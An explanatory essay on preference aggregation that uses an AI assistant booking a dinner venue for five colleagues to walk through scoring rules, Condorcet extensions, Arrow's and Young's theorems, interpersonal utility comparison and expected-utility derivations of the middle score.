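# How an AI agent should combine its users' rankings when it does not know how strongly they feel

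## What does an agent know when it has only its users' rankings?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences into one choice for all of them. It is a central problem of social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and it now spans economics, philosophy and computer science. Elections are the familiar case. In another case, a planner chooses for the group. The planner has no stake of its own in the outcome and wants to do well by the members, like a manager drawing up a holiday rota.

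AI agents increasingly occupy the planner's position, although developers have mostly built them to serve one person at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that choose on behalf of several users. They tested 26 language models on conflicting instructions, access to confidential data and meeting scheduling, and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. Formally, they treat the agent's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each user. Their tests fix the utilities and weights in advance, and they leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work. An agent working in an office has no such numbers, and often has only each user's ranking of the options.

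### Five colleagues and three venues

Suppose an assistant must book one of three venues, A, B or C, for a dinner of five colleagues. Each has sent it a ranking:

| | Two colleagues | Three colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C |
| Second choice | B | B |
| Last choice | C | A |

Three people rank C first and two rank it last. Nobody ranks B first or last. A has fewer first places and more last places than C, so on this evidence the choice is between B and C. The economists Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) showed people this same pattern of rankings in an experiment on how planners choose for a group, reported in *Interpreting the Will of the People*.

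A preference profile lists every user's ranking. Three options allow six strict rankings, so five colleagues could produce 7,776 different profiles, though Ambuehl and Bernheim count only 42 when profiles that differ only in the names of the people or options are treated as the same. A profile contains only ordinal information, which is the order in which each user ranks the options. The assistant knows that the two colleagues in the left column prefer B to C, but not whether they like B almost as much as A or would barely tolerate it. It also doesn't know whether they care more about the dinner than the other three do.

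For now, the five rankings are honest, and each reflects what is good for the colleague who gave it. In other cases, a user might gain by sending in a false ranking, or might rank highly something that is bad for them, such as the restaurant with the worst hygiene record. Ambuehl and Bernheim designed their experiment to keep the planner from considering either possibility.

### What the rankings leave open

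A cardinal utility is a number that measures how good an option is for a user, on a scale where differences are meaningful, so a rise from 20 to 40 is as large a gain as a rise from 60 to 80. The utilities below are invented, but in every row they match the rankings that all five colleagues sent to the assistant.

| | Each of the two: A, B, C | Each of the three: A, B, C | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
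|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good compromise | 100, 80, 0 | 0, 80, 100 | 200 | **400** | 300 |
| Poor compromise | 100, 20, 0 | 0, 20, 100 | 200 | 100 | **300** |
| Unequal stakes | 100, 20, 0 | 0, 2, 10 | **200** | 46 | 30 |

B has the highest total value if everyone would enjoy it, but C does if everyone would merely put up with B. If each colleague's favorite is worth 100 to them and their last choice 0, C's total is 300, and B's is higher only if the five colleagues value B at more than 60 on average. The rankings show only that each person values B somewhere between 0 and 100, so the agent can't tell whether B or C has the higher total.

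In the row with unequal stakes, A comes out far ahead, although C has more first places and fewer last places. A planner who saw only the rankings, and who treated all colleagues and all venues alike, would have no reason to pick A. The relative spacing of each colleague's preferences is the same as in the row above, and the three colleagues still place B a fifth of the way up from their last choice to their first. The only difference is that these three care a tenth as much about the whole question.

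Even if the planner knew each person's cardinal utilities, it would therefore still need a way to compare utility between people before adding them up, such as the judgment that a move from C to A does one colleague ten times as much good as it does another harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes this precise by specifying which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. If the information is only ordinal, one may change each person's numbers in any way that preserves their order, so all three rows of the table are the same situation. If utility is cardinal but not comparable between people, one may multiply each person's numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, and both constants may differ from person to person. The good compromise is then a different situation from the other two, but the poor compromise and the unequal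 stakes remain indistinguishable. Sums of utility are meaningful only when the multiplier has to be the same for everybody.

The added constant may still differ from person to person, since adding 50 points to one colleague's score at every venue raises all three totals by 50 and leaves their order unchanged. A planner who wants to protect whoever comes off worst needs to compare people's levels instead, such as whether one colleague would be worse off at C than another would be at A. The sizes of gains and losses do not matter for this.

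Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense. Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the early 1950s gave the field its modern form, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen thought that a planner who is judging which outcome is best for people, rather than counting votes, may be justified in using more than rankings and may even need to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to defend if utility is a feeling that each person knows only from the inside than if it is something like a share of resources.

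A planner who scores everyone's favorite as 100 and everyone's last choice as 0, as in the first two rows, assumes that they all have the same amount at stake in the dinner. The Encyclopedia also warns that this kind of scale may be unfair, because it treats a modest person content with cheap food as exactly as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

### Why not ask for numbers?

The usual reason for relying on rankings is that people find them easier to give than utilities. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, cites research in psychology and behavioral economics on how hard it is for people to construct utilities and state them precisely, whereas most people can compare and order options with little trouble. An agent can also often infer an order from behavior. If a colleague keeps booking one restaurant when another is available, the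 agent can tell which they prefer, but seldom by how much.

The evidence that rankings take less effort than numbers is mixed. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) cites research in which ratings were cheaper and easier to give than comparisons between pairs, though ratings are bad at separating options that lie close together. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five people how much they would pay to get the better of two chatbot answers instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The participants reported informally that naming a sum took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than picking the better answer. If these five people's impressions are representative, naming a sum takes little extra effort, so effort alone is a weak reason for doing without numbers.

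Comparability is the harder problem, because even if colleagues are willing to rate every venue out of ten, they may not mean the same thing by a seven. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objectively right answer for everyone. Respondents used the scales in substantially different ways, and these differences correlated with demographic traits. It is unsettled how much this damages comparisons. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, a working paper on happiness surveys, treats it as an open question whether two people who both report a happiness of 7 out of 10 are equally happy.

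A rich colleague may offer more money than a poor one for a smaller benefit, so money is an imperfect common scale, although Whitfill and Slocum chose it partly because it looks like one. They also propose dividing each participant's sums by their standard deviation to put all participants on the same scale. This suits their purpose of estimating what a single developer wants from a model. But the same correction would erase the whole difference between the poor compromise and the unequal stakes if it were applied to the five colleagues.

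An agent may have only rankings because its designers chose to discard estimates of how strongly people feel. The Habermas Machine is an AI system that drafts statements that people with opposing opinions might all endorse. One of its models predicts how strongly each participant would agree with each draft, but the system then converts these predictions into rankings and combines only the rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that an earlier version combined the strengths of agreement directly. That approach required the "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and it may reward participants who exaggerate.

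### Scoring rules and the middle score

The assistant still has to book a table. Scoring rules are one family of methods that need only the rankings. A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for its place in each user's ranking, adds up the points, and picks the option with the highest total. With three options, a first place can earn 1 point and a last place 0, so scoring rules differ only in the middle score s, the points between 0 and 1 that a second place earns.

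Fixing the two ends in this way does not affect the order of the options. A club that awards 3, 2 and 1 points is using s = 1/2 in other units. Its totals for the three venues would be 9, 10 and 11, which put them in the same order as the totals of 2, 2.5 and 3 in standard units.

For the five colleagues the totals are:

- A: 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2
- B: 5 × s = 5s
- C: 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3

A can never win, because C always has more points. B wins when 5s is greater than 3, that is, exactly when s exceeds 3/5, and at 3/5 B and C tie. Three scoring rules are well known enough to have names:

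| Rule | Middle score s | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Borda | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | C |
| Antiplurality | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | B |

The plurality rule counts only first places. The antiplurality rule, or negative voting, counts every place except last equally, so the option with the fewest last places wins. The Borda rule awards points in equal steps from one rank to the next. Borda, whom Ambuehl and Bernheim quote, defended the equal steps by arguing that a bare ranking gives no reason to think the voter places the middle candidate nearer to the top one than to the bottom one.

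The cutoff of 3/5 is the average of 60 out of 100 from the table of utilities. An agent that applies a scoring rule chooses as if the gap in utility between first and last choice were the same for every user, with the second choice a fraction s of the way up from the last. A middle score of 0.8 fits the good compromise exactly, and 0.2 fits the poor one. No middle score fits the unequal stakes, because no scoring rule can pick A from these rankings. However, a planner with no belief about utilities could also prefer a high s, because they think it is bad in itself to leave a person with their last choice.

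Switching from C to B moves two colleagues from their last choice to their second, so each gains s points. It moves three from their first choice to their second, so each loses 1 − s. When s is above 1/2, moving someone from last choice to second counts for more than moving someone from second to first. Such a scoring rule is called concave because points rise more steeply at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. Ambuehl and Bernheim interpret concave rules as an aversion to giving people their least favorite option, and rules with s below 1/2 as an attraction to giving them their favorite.

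The assistant books B only if 2s exceeds 3(1 − s), which means that sparing one colleague a last place must count for more than one and a half times as much as giving one colleague a first. Concavity alone does not guarantee this. With s = 0.55, the assistant would give more weight to sparing a colleague a last place than to giving one a first, but it would still book C, because choosing B would lose three first choices and avoid only two last choices.

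If one of the two colleagues who favor A instead ranked the venues C, B, A, then C would have 4 points, B would still have 5s, and the cutoff for s would rise to 4/5. When everyone ranks the compromise second, it wins only if s exceeds the share of people who rank the leading rival first. An assistant with s = 0.7 would overrule three of the five colleagues for the sake of the other two, but not four for the sake of one.

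## Which rules can combine rankings, and why is none beyond objection?

The main alternative to scoring rules, which add up points, is to compare options two at a time. The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and Condorcet argued that a group should choose it. Three of the five colleagues prefer C to both A and B, so C is the Condorcet winner, by three votes to two each time. An assistant using this rule would book C however strongly the other two colleagues dislike it.

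With only two options, majority rule is hard to object to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Scoring rules give the same answer as majority rule when there are two options, because they just count first places, but with three or more, the rules can give different answers.

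An older worry is that when a group chooses repeatedly, the same people may lose every time. If the five colleagues dine together every month and their tastes stay the same, majority rule always picks C, and the same two people always get their last choice. Ambuehl and Bernheim connect this with what John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority, and they think the Borda rule protects minorities better. The Borda rule also picks C here, however, so it would not help these two colleagues.

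### Runoffs, quotas and worst ranks

Runoff rules remove weak options until one has more than half of the first places. France elects its president with a version that keeps only the top two candidates for a second round. The Hare rule, better known as ranked-choice voting, repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, and the Coombs rule removes the one with the most last places. C already has three of the five first places, so it wins under all of these rules before any option is removed.

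In a runoff, an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 17 voters. Six rank the options A, B, C, five rank them C, A, B, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them B, A, C. C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to first place, B drops out instead, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Under a scoring rule, moving an option up can't make it lose, because a higher place never earns fewer points.

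A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority. C has 60 percent support against either rival, so a two-thirds requirement doesn't select a venue unless the assistant has a default. If B is the standing booking, B stays. Such a rule deliberately favors the default, which can be reasonable, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Under a unanimity rule, the assistant may discard a venue only if everyone prefers the same other venue to it. The five colleagues disagree about every pair, so all three venues remain.

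Maximin on ranks picks the option whose worst place in anyone's ranking is highest. B wins because nobody ranks it below second, while A and C are each somebody's last choice. *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules*, by Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, points out that the number of points each rank earns makes no difference, as long as higher ranks earn more. But one person in a hundred could block a venue that the other 99 all rank first, and if each of the three venues is somebody's last choice, they all tie.

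A finer version, leximin, keeps comparing the options after such a tie. With three options, it picks the one with the fewest last places and breaks ties by the most first places. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that leximin on ranks is itself a scoring rule for any fixed number of people and options. For five people and three venues, any s above 4/5 and below 1 produces it, because sparing one person their last choice then outweighs giving four people their first choice instead of their second.

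### Majorities that run in a circle

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose that three colleagues rank the venues as follows:

- Ann: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cara: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the assistant held a vote between two venues and then a second vote between the winner and the remaining venue, the remaining venue would always win, so the result would depend on which pair it started with. For example, if it started with A against B, A would win the first vote and then lose to C.

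Cycles like this are uncommon in small groups. Five people ranking three options can produce 7,776 profiles, of which 540, or about 7 percent, contain a cycle. If all profiles are equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of people and options grow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

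The economist Duncan Black found a condition that rules out cycles when the number of people is odd. The options must lie along a line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and everyone must like an option less the farther it lies from their favorite in either direction. The median person's favorite is then the Condorcet winner. The rankings of the original five colleagues fit this pattern. B is in the middle of the line, but the median colleague's favorite is C, so C is the Condorcet winner.

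Condorcet extensions are rules that pick the Condorcet winner when there is one and use another method when there isn't. Any extension that treats all people alike and all options alike must declare a tie among Ann, Ben and Cara's venues, because the three venues are in the same position. Extensions can pick different winners when the majorities differ in size. Suppose two people rank the venues A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2.

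| Extension | What it picks when there is a cycle | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Best record of wins and losses | A, B and C tie |
| Simpson–Kramer | Option whose worst defeat is smallest | A and B tie |
| Dodgson | Option that needs the fewest swaps in people's rankings to become the Condorcet winner | A and B tie |
| Black | Highest Borda total | B |
| Nanson | Last option left after repeatedly dropping those with below-average Borda totals | A |

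The Simpson–Kramer rule is also called "maximin", although it is based on defeats, not ranks. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), a study of three-candidate elections, argues that this rule and two of its refinements, including Nanson's, suit them well. But a designer who has settled on a Condorcet extension still has to choose which one, and here that choice decides between A and B.

### Borda against Condorcet

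An agent needs only the number of people who rank each option first, second and last to apply a scoring rule, and only the head-to-head tallies to apply a majority rule. It cannot work out either set of numbers from the other.

Position counts and head-to-head votes each leave out information that the other includes. Ann, Ben and Cara give each venue one first place, one second place and one last place. Three people who ranked the venues A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C would produce the same counts, but every majority would be reversed. If one person ranks the venues A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every head-to-head vote is a tie, and B is second for both. If their rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, every vote is still a tie but A is second for both, so the head-to-head results aren't enough to identify the compromise.

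The same substitution works on the five colleagues' rankings. Suppose two of them ranked the venues B, A, C; two ranked them C, A, B; and one ranked them C, B, A. Every head-to-head result would stay the same, so C would still be the Condorcet winner. But four people would now rank A second, and a scoring rule with s = 0.8 would pick A instead of B.

The Borda rule is an exception, because an agent can calculate its totals from either kind of count. An option's Borda total is proportional to the number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. B gets three votes against A and two against C, and at half a point per vote its total is 2.5. Only a middle score of s = 1/2 lets the agent calculate totals from head-to-head votes. Two people who rank the venues A, B, C and C, B, A give B a total of 2s, while two who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B give it 1. Every head-to-head contest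 is tied one to one in both cases, so B's total must be the same in both, and 2s equals 1 only when s = 1/2.

Condorcet's and Borda's rules can therefore give different results from the same tallies, because Condorcet's depends only on which contests an option wins, while Borda's also counts the margins. Borda's case depends on his argument for equal steps between ranks. Condorcet objected that the Borda rule "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments", as Ambuehl and Bernheim quote him. He thought a choice between Peter and Paul should be based on the votes that compare the two, not on those that compare either of them with Jack.

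Condorcet had an example with 81 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, so A is the Condorcet winner. B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places. A scoring rule could put A ahead only by giving more points for a second place than for a first. Condorcet took this as a reason to reject every scoring rule.

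The mathematician Donald Saari draws the opposite lesson from the same voters. He removes 30 voters whose rankings form a cycle, ten each with A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and three more who form a cycle in the other direction. Each group is symmetrical between the options, so he argues that its members' opinions should cancel out. The remaining 48 voters all rank C last, and 28 of them rank B first while 20 rank A first, which makes B the clear choice.

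The dispute is over whether a cycle counts as a tie. A defender of Condorcet can reply that 20 of the 30 voters in the large cycle prefer A to B, and that Saari discards those preferences when he treats the group as neutral. Saari can answer that the same 30 voters also prefer B to C and C to A by the same margin, so they give no overall support to anyone. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no Condorcet extension can cancel such cycles in every case.

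### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule at all could avoid such trouble. Instead of examining rules one by one, he listed conditions that a good rule should meet. Arrow's rules have to rank all the options, which is more than the assistant needs to do to book a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
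- Social ordering: the answer ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never runs in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

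Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule for a finite group meets all five conditions. A common proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if, for any pair of options, the collective ranking puts one above the other whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. By weak Pareto, the five colleagues together are decisive. The proof shows that if a rule meets the first four conditions, one colleague must also be decisive alone, and is therefore a dictator.

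The first step is to show that a group is decisive if it gets its way on a single pair against everyone else's opposition. Suppose the members of a group always get A above B, even when all outsiders prefer B. Suppose also that the members rank A first, B second and C third, while every outsider ranks B above both A and C. The collective ranking then has A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because everybody agrees on that, so it must have A above C. The outsiders may have ranked A and C either way, and by independence only people's rankings of A against C can affect the result for that pair. So the group can always get A above C. Similar steps extend this to every other pair.

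The second step divides a decisive group into two parts. Suppose members of the first part rank the options A, B, C, members of the second rank them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, as in the cycle. Everyone in the decisive group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking has B above C. If it also has A above C, the first part has got its way against everyone else, because nobody outside that part prefers A to C. Otherwise it must have B above A, and the second part has got its way, because only its members prefer B to A. Either way, one part is decisive without the other. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive person.

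Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, and the Borda rule fails independence. Relaxing social ordering achieves little, even though the assistant needs to book only one venue. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict collective preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, the rule must give each member of some group a veto. One such rule gives everyone a veto. For the five colleagues, it declares all three venues tied, so it doesn't help the assistant choose which to book.

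### When a losing option changes the result

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed condition, and it bears directly on concave scoring rules. With s = 0.7, B has 3.5 points, C has 3 and A has 2, so the assistant books B. If A is removed from the rankings, two colleagues rank B first and three rank C first, so the assistant books C. Removing the last-place option has changed the winner. This happens for every s above 3/5.

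Arrow's condition is strictly about changes in people's rankings, and the rule breaks that version too. Suppose all three venues remain, but the two colleagues who ranked A first now rank the venues B, C, A. Nobody has changed how they rank B against C, but C now has 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4 points and B has 2 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.1, so their order has reversed.

Arrow illustrated the condition with a different case, in which a candidate dies after the vote but nobody's preferences change. If A turns out to be fully booked, the assistant can keep the totals from the original three-way rankings, cross off A and choose B, which has the higher remaining total. It gets C only if it deletes A from the rankings and scores them again. A designer has to choose between these procedures.

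Condorcet would call the reversal a plain mistake. C wins a vote between B and C alone, and May's theorem gives good reasons to trust a majority between two options. A venue that nobody is going to visit seems a poor reason to overturn that vote. If adding such a venue can change the winner, whoever writes the list also has power over the result. A person who wanted B and knew the colleagues' tastes could make B win by adding A to a list of only B and C. An AI agent that draws up the options itself has this power whether or not it means to use it. Some theorists also defend independence because rules that break it give people a reason to misreport their rankings, which a later section discusses.

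On the other side, the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" misleads, because Arrow's condition also excludes opinions of options that are actually available. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have been absurd to decide between George W. Bush and Al Gore by how voters ranked them against Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also rules out considering how voters ranked them against Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, just as A is on the colleagues' list.

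Fairness can also depend on a third option. In Marc Fleurbaey's example, Ann and Bob divide some apples and oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask whether each would prefer to swap baskets. The swap is a separate option, so under independence their answers cannot affect the choice between the original division and any other.

The economist Eric Maskin, in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it keeps a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition, under which the comparison of two options may also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. The Borda rule is the only rule that meets both this condition and several others that nearly all familiar rules meet.

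Maskin's argument supports concave rules less than it may seem to. When the two colleagues move A from the top of their rankings to the bottom, no option comes between B and C before or after, so even his weaker condition requires the order of B and C in the combined ranking to stay the same. The Borda rule satisfies this, with C half a point ahead both times. With s = 0.7 the order reverses, because moving from third to second adds 0.7 points and moving from second to first adds only 0.3. A defender of that rule has to argue that being last matters in itself, or that people's last two choices are further apart than their first two. An agent can try to estimate those gaps from expected utilities, as the next section explains.

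Maskin supports the Borda rule for judging social welfare, but for political elections he argues for electing the Condorcet winner, in a primer he co-wrote for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government. The assistant's task is closer to judging welfare, since it is trying to do well by the five colleagues and is not conducting an election among them. It is therefore reasonable to let A's position count as evidence, but not to let the list change after the rankings are in. An agent with a concave rule has good reason to fix its list of options beforehand.

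### Merging two groups

Suppose two teams are planning a joint dinner, and each team, choosing separately, would pick B. It would be strange if their combined rankings led to C. A condition called reinforcement rules this out. It requires that if two separate groups have any winning options in common, exactly those options win when the groups are merged. Scoring rules always meet this condition, because each option's total in the merged group is the sum of its totals in the two separate groups.

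The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved the converse in 1975. Any rule that treats people alike, treats options alike, satisfies reinforcement and is continuous must be a scoring rule. Continuity means that if one group picks A and another picks B, adding enough copies of the first group to the second will make the combined group pick A. Researchers have since characterized scoring rules in many other ways, and *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules* mentions a list of more than forty such results.

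Condorcet extensions therefore can't meet all of Young's conditions, and the one they break is reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof with two teams:

| Team | Rankings |
|---|---|
| Six people | Two A, B, C; two B, C, A; two C, A, B |
| Three people | One A, B, C; two B, A, C |

B is the smaller team's Condorcet winner. The larger team has a cycle of the kind Saari wanted to cancel, so a Condorcet extension could in principle pick any option there. If B is among the larger team's winners, then by reinforcement B must be the only winner for all nine people together. But among the nine, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet extension has to pick A. B therefore can't be among the larger team's winners. Changing the smaller team's rankings lets us rule out A and C in the same way, which leaves the larger team with no possible winner.

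The conflict between Condorcet's criterion and reinforcement can be avoided in very small groups. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* shows that, with three options, some refinements of the Simpson–Kramer rule satisfy both conditions for up to seven people, but no rule does for eight or more. An assistant for five colleagues could therefore meet both conditions, but an assistant for a department of eight or more could not.

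Condorcet extensions have a related weakness, the no-show paradox, in which someone gets a better result by not submitting a ranking. Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options and enough people, every Condorcet extension is subject to it. With three options, some Condorcet extensions avoid it. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice*, those whose result never changes when the whole group is copied several times are all refinements of the Simpson–Kramer rule.

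Young's theorem is a strong argument for using some scoring rule when an agent combines the choices of many teams. It doesn't show which one to use, because every s from 0 to 1 meets Young's conditions. *The socially acceptable scoring rule* (2018) adds a test, which an option passes if at least as many people place it in the top half of their rankings as in the bottom half. Exactly one scoring rule always picks options that pass.

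With three options, the test compares first places with last places, and the rule that satisfies it is Borda's. An option's Borda total is above average only if it has more first places than last places, and a winner's total can't be below average. But the test ignores second places, which a defender of compromise will not accept. Suppose six people out of seven rank B second, the seventh ranks it last, and A and C split the first places four to three. B fails the test, with one last place and no first places. Yet if a second place is worth s = 0.7 points, B gets 4.2 points and can win.

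### Last-ranked and worst off

Arrow's conditions allow a rule to use nothing but rankings. Amartya Sen showed that supplying each person's cardinal utility is not enough to escape the impossibility if the numbers are on separate scales for different people. Comparisons between people do provide an escape. Sen and Kevin Roberts worked out how the available rules depend on which comparisons one accepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three cases:

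| What one can compare | Example | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of welfare | Is Ann worse off at B than Ben is at C? | Maximin: make the worst-off person as well off as possible |
| Gains and losses | Does moving from C to B help Ann more than it hurts Ben? | Utilitarianism: the highest total |
| Position relative to a common line | Is Ann below the line at B? | Head count: the fewest people below the line |

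Even when people's welfare levels, gains and losses can all be compared, a planner must still choose a rule. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that a few further requirements, including equal treatment of people and a weak demand for equity, leave only two kinds: rules that protect the worst off, then the second worst off, and so on, and rules that maximize total welfare.

Maximin on ranks has a similar name to the welfare rule in the table, but it uses none of the information that the welfare rule needs. In the following invented case, the three colleagues who like C have severe food allergies. C can cook for them properly, B has one dish that they can eat, and A has almost nothing. The other two can eat anywhere and simply prefer the music at A. On a scale of welfare that is comparable between people, the levels might be:

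| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Each of the three | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Lowest level | 5 | 20 | **60** |

These numbers match the rankings that the assistant received. Maximin on ranks picks B, because nobody ranks B last. A planner who cared about the worst-off person would pick C, where the lowest level is 60 instead of 20. The two colleagues who rank C last are better off there than anyone else is at any venue. The "good compromise" utilities from the previous section give the same rankings, but if they are read as levels on a common scale, the same planner would pick B, where everyone is at 80.

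An agent that uses a high s to protect people from their last choice is therefore not necessarily protecting those who are badly off. It could defend the rule by assuming that everyone would be about equally well off with their last choice, but rankings don't show that. Facts about the people and the venues are more useful, such as who has an allergy, who would have to travel for an hour, or who can't afford the menu.

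The head-count rule needs the least extra information. The assistant could ask each colleague which venues would be unacceptable. In the case above, the three with allergies might name A and B and the other two would name none, so the assistant could choose C. The answers are useful only if everyone means roughly the same thing by "unacceptable". The same difficulty affects proposals to replace rankings with grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that picking the option with the highest median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

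## Can an agent infer how strongly users feel from where they rank an option?

An agent can't tell from rankings how much users like each option, but it may know how much people usually like options of that kind. If most restaurants are good and a few are dreadful, a colleague's second choice out of three is probably good, and their last choice might be dreadful. If most are mediocre and a few are superb, the second choice is probably mediocre. Economists have turned this reasoning into a method for choosing the middle score s.

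### From ranks to points

Suppose the assistant wants to book the venue with the highest expected total utility. It assumes that each colleague's utility for each venue is a separate random draw from one distribution that it knows, and that utilities are comparable between people.

The expected total for B is the sum of five expected utilities, one for each colleague. Because the draws are separate, one colleague's ranking says nothing about another's utilities, so the assistant can estimate what B is worth to each person from that person's ranking alone. It also has no prior opinion about the venues, so a second place means the same for B as it would for A or C. If e1, e2 and e3 are the expected utilities of a first, second and last choice, an option's expected total is:

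(first places × e1) + (second places × e2) + (last places × e3)

This is a scoring rule. To put it on the standard scale, subtract e3 from all three numbers and divide by e1 − e3. A first place then earns 1 point, a last place earns 0, and a second place earns:

s = (e2 − e3) / (e1 − e3)

The middle score is the average gap between second and last choice, divided by the average gap between first and last.

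Pierre-Simon Laplace judged voting rules by expected utility in 1795, but researchers then neglected the approach for about 170 years, as Pivato (2016) recounts in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*. Weber (1978) revived it in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, assuming that utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. He showed that, under this assumption, the Borda rule is the best scoring rule for large groups and does markedly better than plurality with three or more candidates.

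*On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) gives the general derivation above. It holds for any number of people and options, and shows that no other rule that uses only rankings has a higher expected total utility. Boutilier and colleagues proved a slightly stronger version, in which a user's utilities for different options may depend on one another as long as the distribution favors no option in advance. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) extended the result to users with different distributions, in which case each user needs their own set of points.

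These results concern averages, so the option with the highest expected total may not have the highest actual total. If utilities are spread evenly over a range, C has the highest expected total for the five colleagues, but there is more than a one in four chance that B's actual total is higher. Pivato proved that as the number of people grows, the probability that the scoring rule picks the option with the highest actual total approaches one, provided that this option's lead in average utility doesn't shrink toward zero. Pivato (2014) showed that under other plausible assumptions about how utilities arise, every Condorcet extension also picks the option with the highest total in a large group.

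### Three beliefs about the venues

The assistant's choice for the five colleagues depends on which distribution it believes in. The three below give three different middle scores.

| Belief about venues | First, second and last choice worth on average | s | Expected total for A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread (uniform) | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.50 | **2.75** |
| Mostly mediocre, a few superb (exponential) | 11/6, 5/6, 1/3 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 4.17 | **6.17** |
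| Mostly good, a few terrible (mirror image) | −1/3, −5/6, −11/6 | 2/3 | −6.17 | **−4.17** | −4.67 |

Under the uniform distribution, a utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Boutilier and colleagues find the average utilities by placing four points at random on a circle with a circumference of 1. The points divide the circle into four arcs, each with an average length of 1/4. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line from 0 to 1. The other three points are at random positions on that line, and on average they lie at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. These averages are equally spaced, so s = 1/2, which is the Borda rule.

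Under the exponential distribution, low utilities are common and high ones are rare, but there is no upper limit. Three utilities drawn from it behave as if they rose together from zero, each with a constant chance of stopping and an average rise of 1. While all three are rising, the next stop comes after 1/3 on average. With two still rising it takes another 1/2, and the last one rises by a further 1. The last choice is therefore worth 1/3 on average, the second 5/6 and the first 11/6. The gap at the top is twice the gap at the bottom, so s = 1/3. B now falls even further behind A, because two chances of a very good evening are worth more than five mediocre ones.

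The mirror-image belief is that the exponential distribution describes how far each venue falls short of a perfect evening, which counts as zero. This swaps the two gaps and raises s to 2/3. Only this belief leads the assistant to book B.

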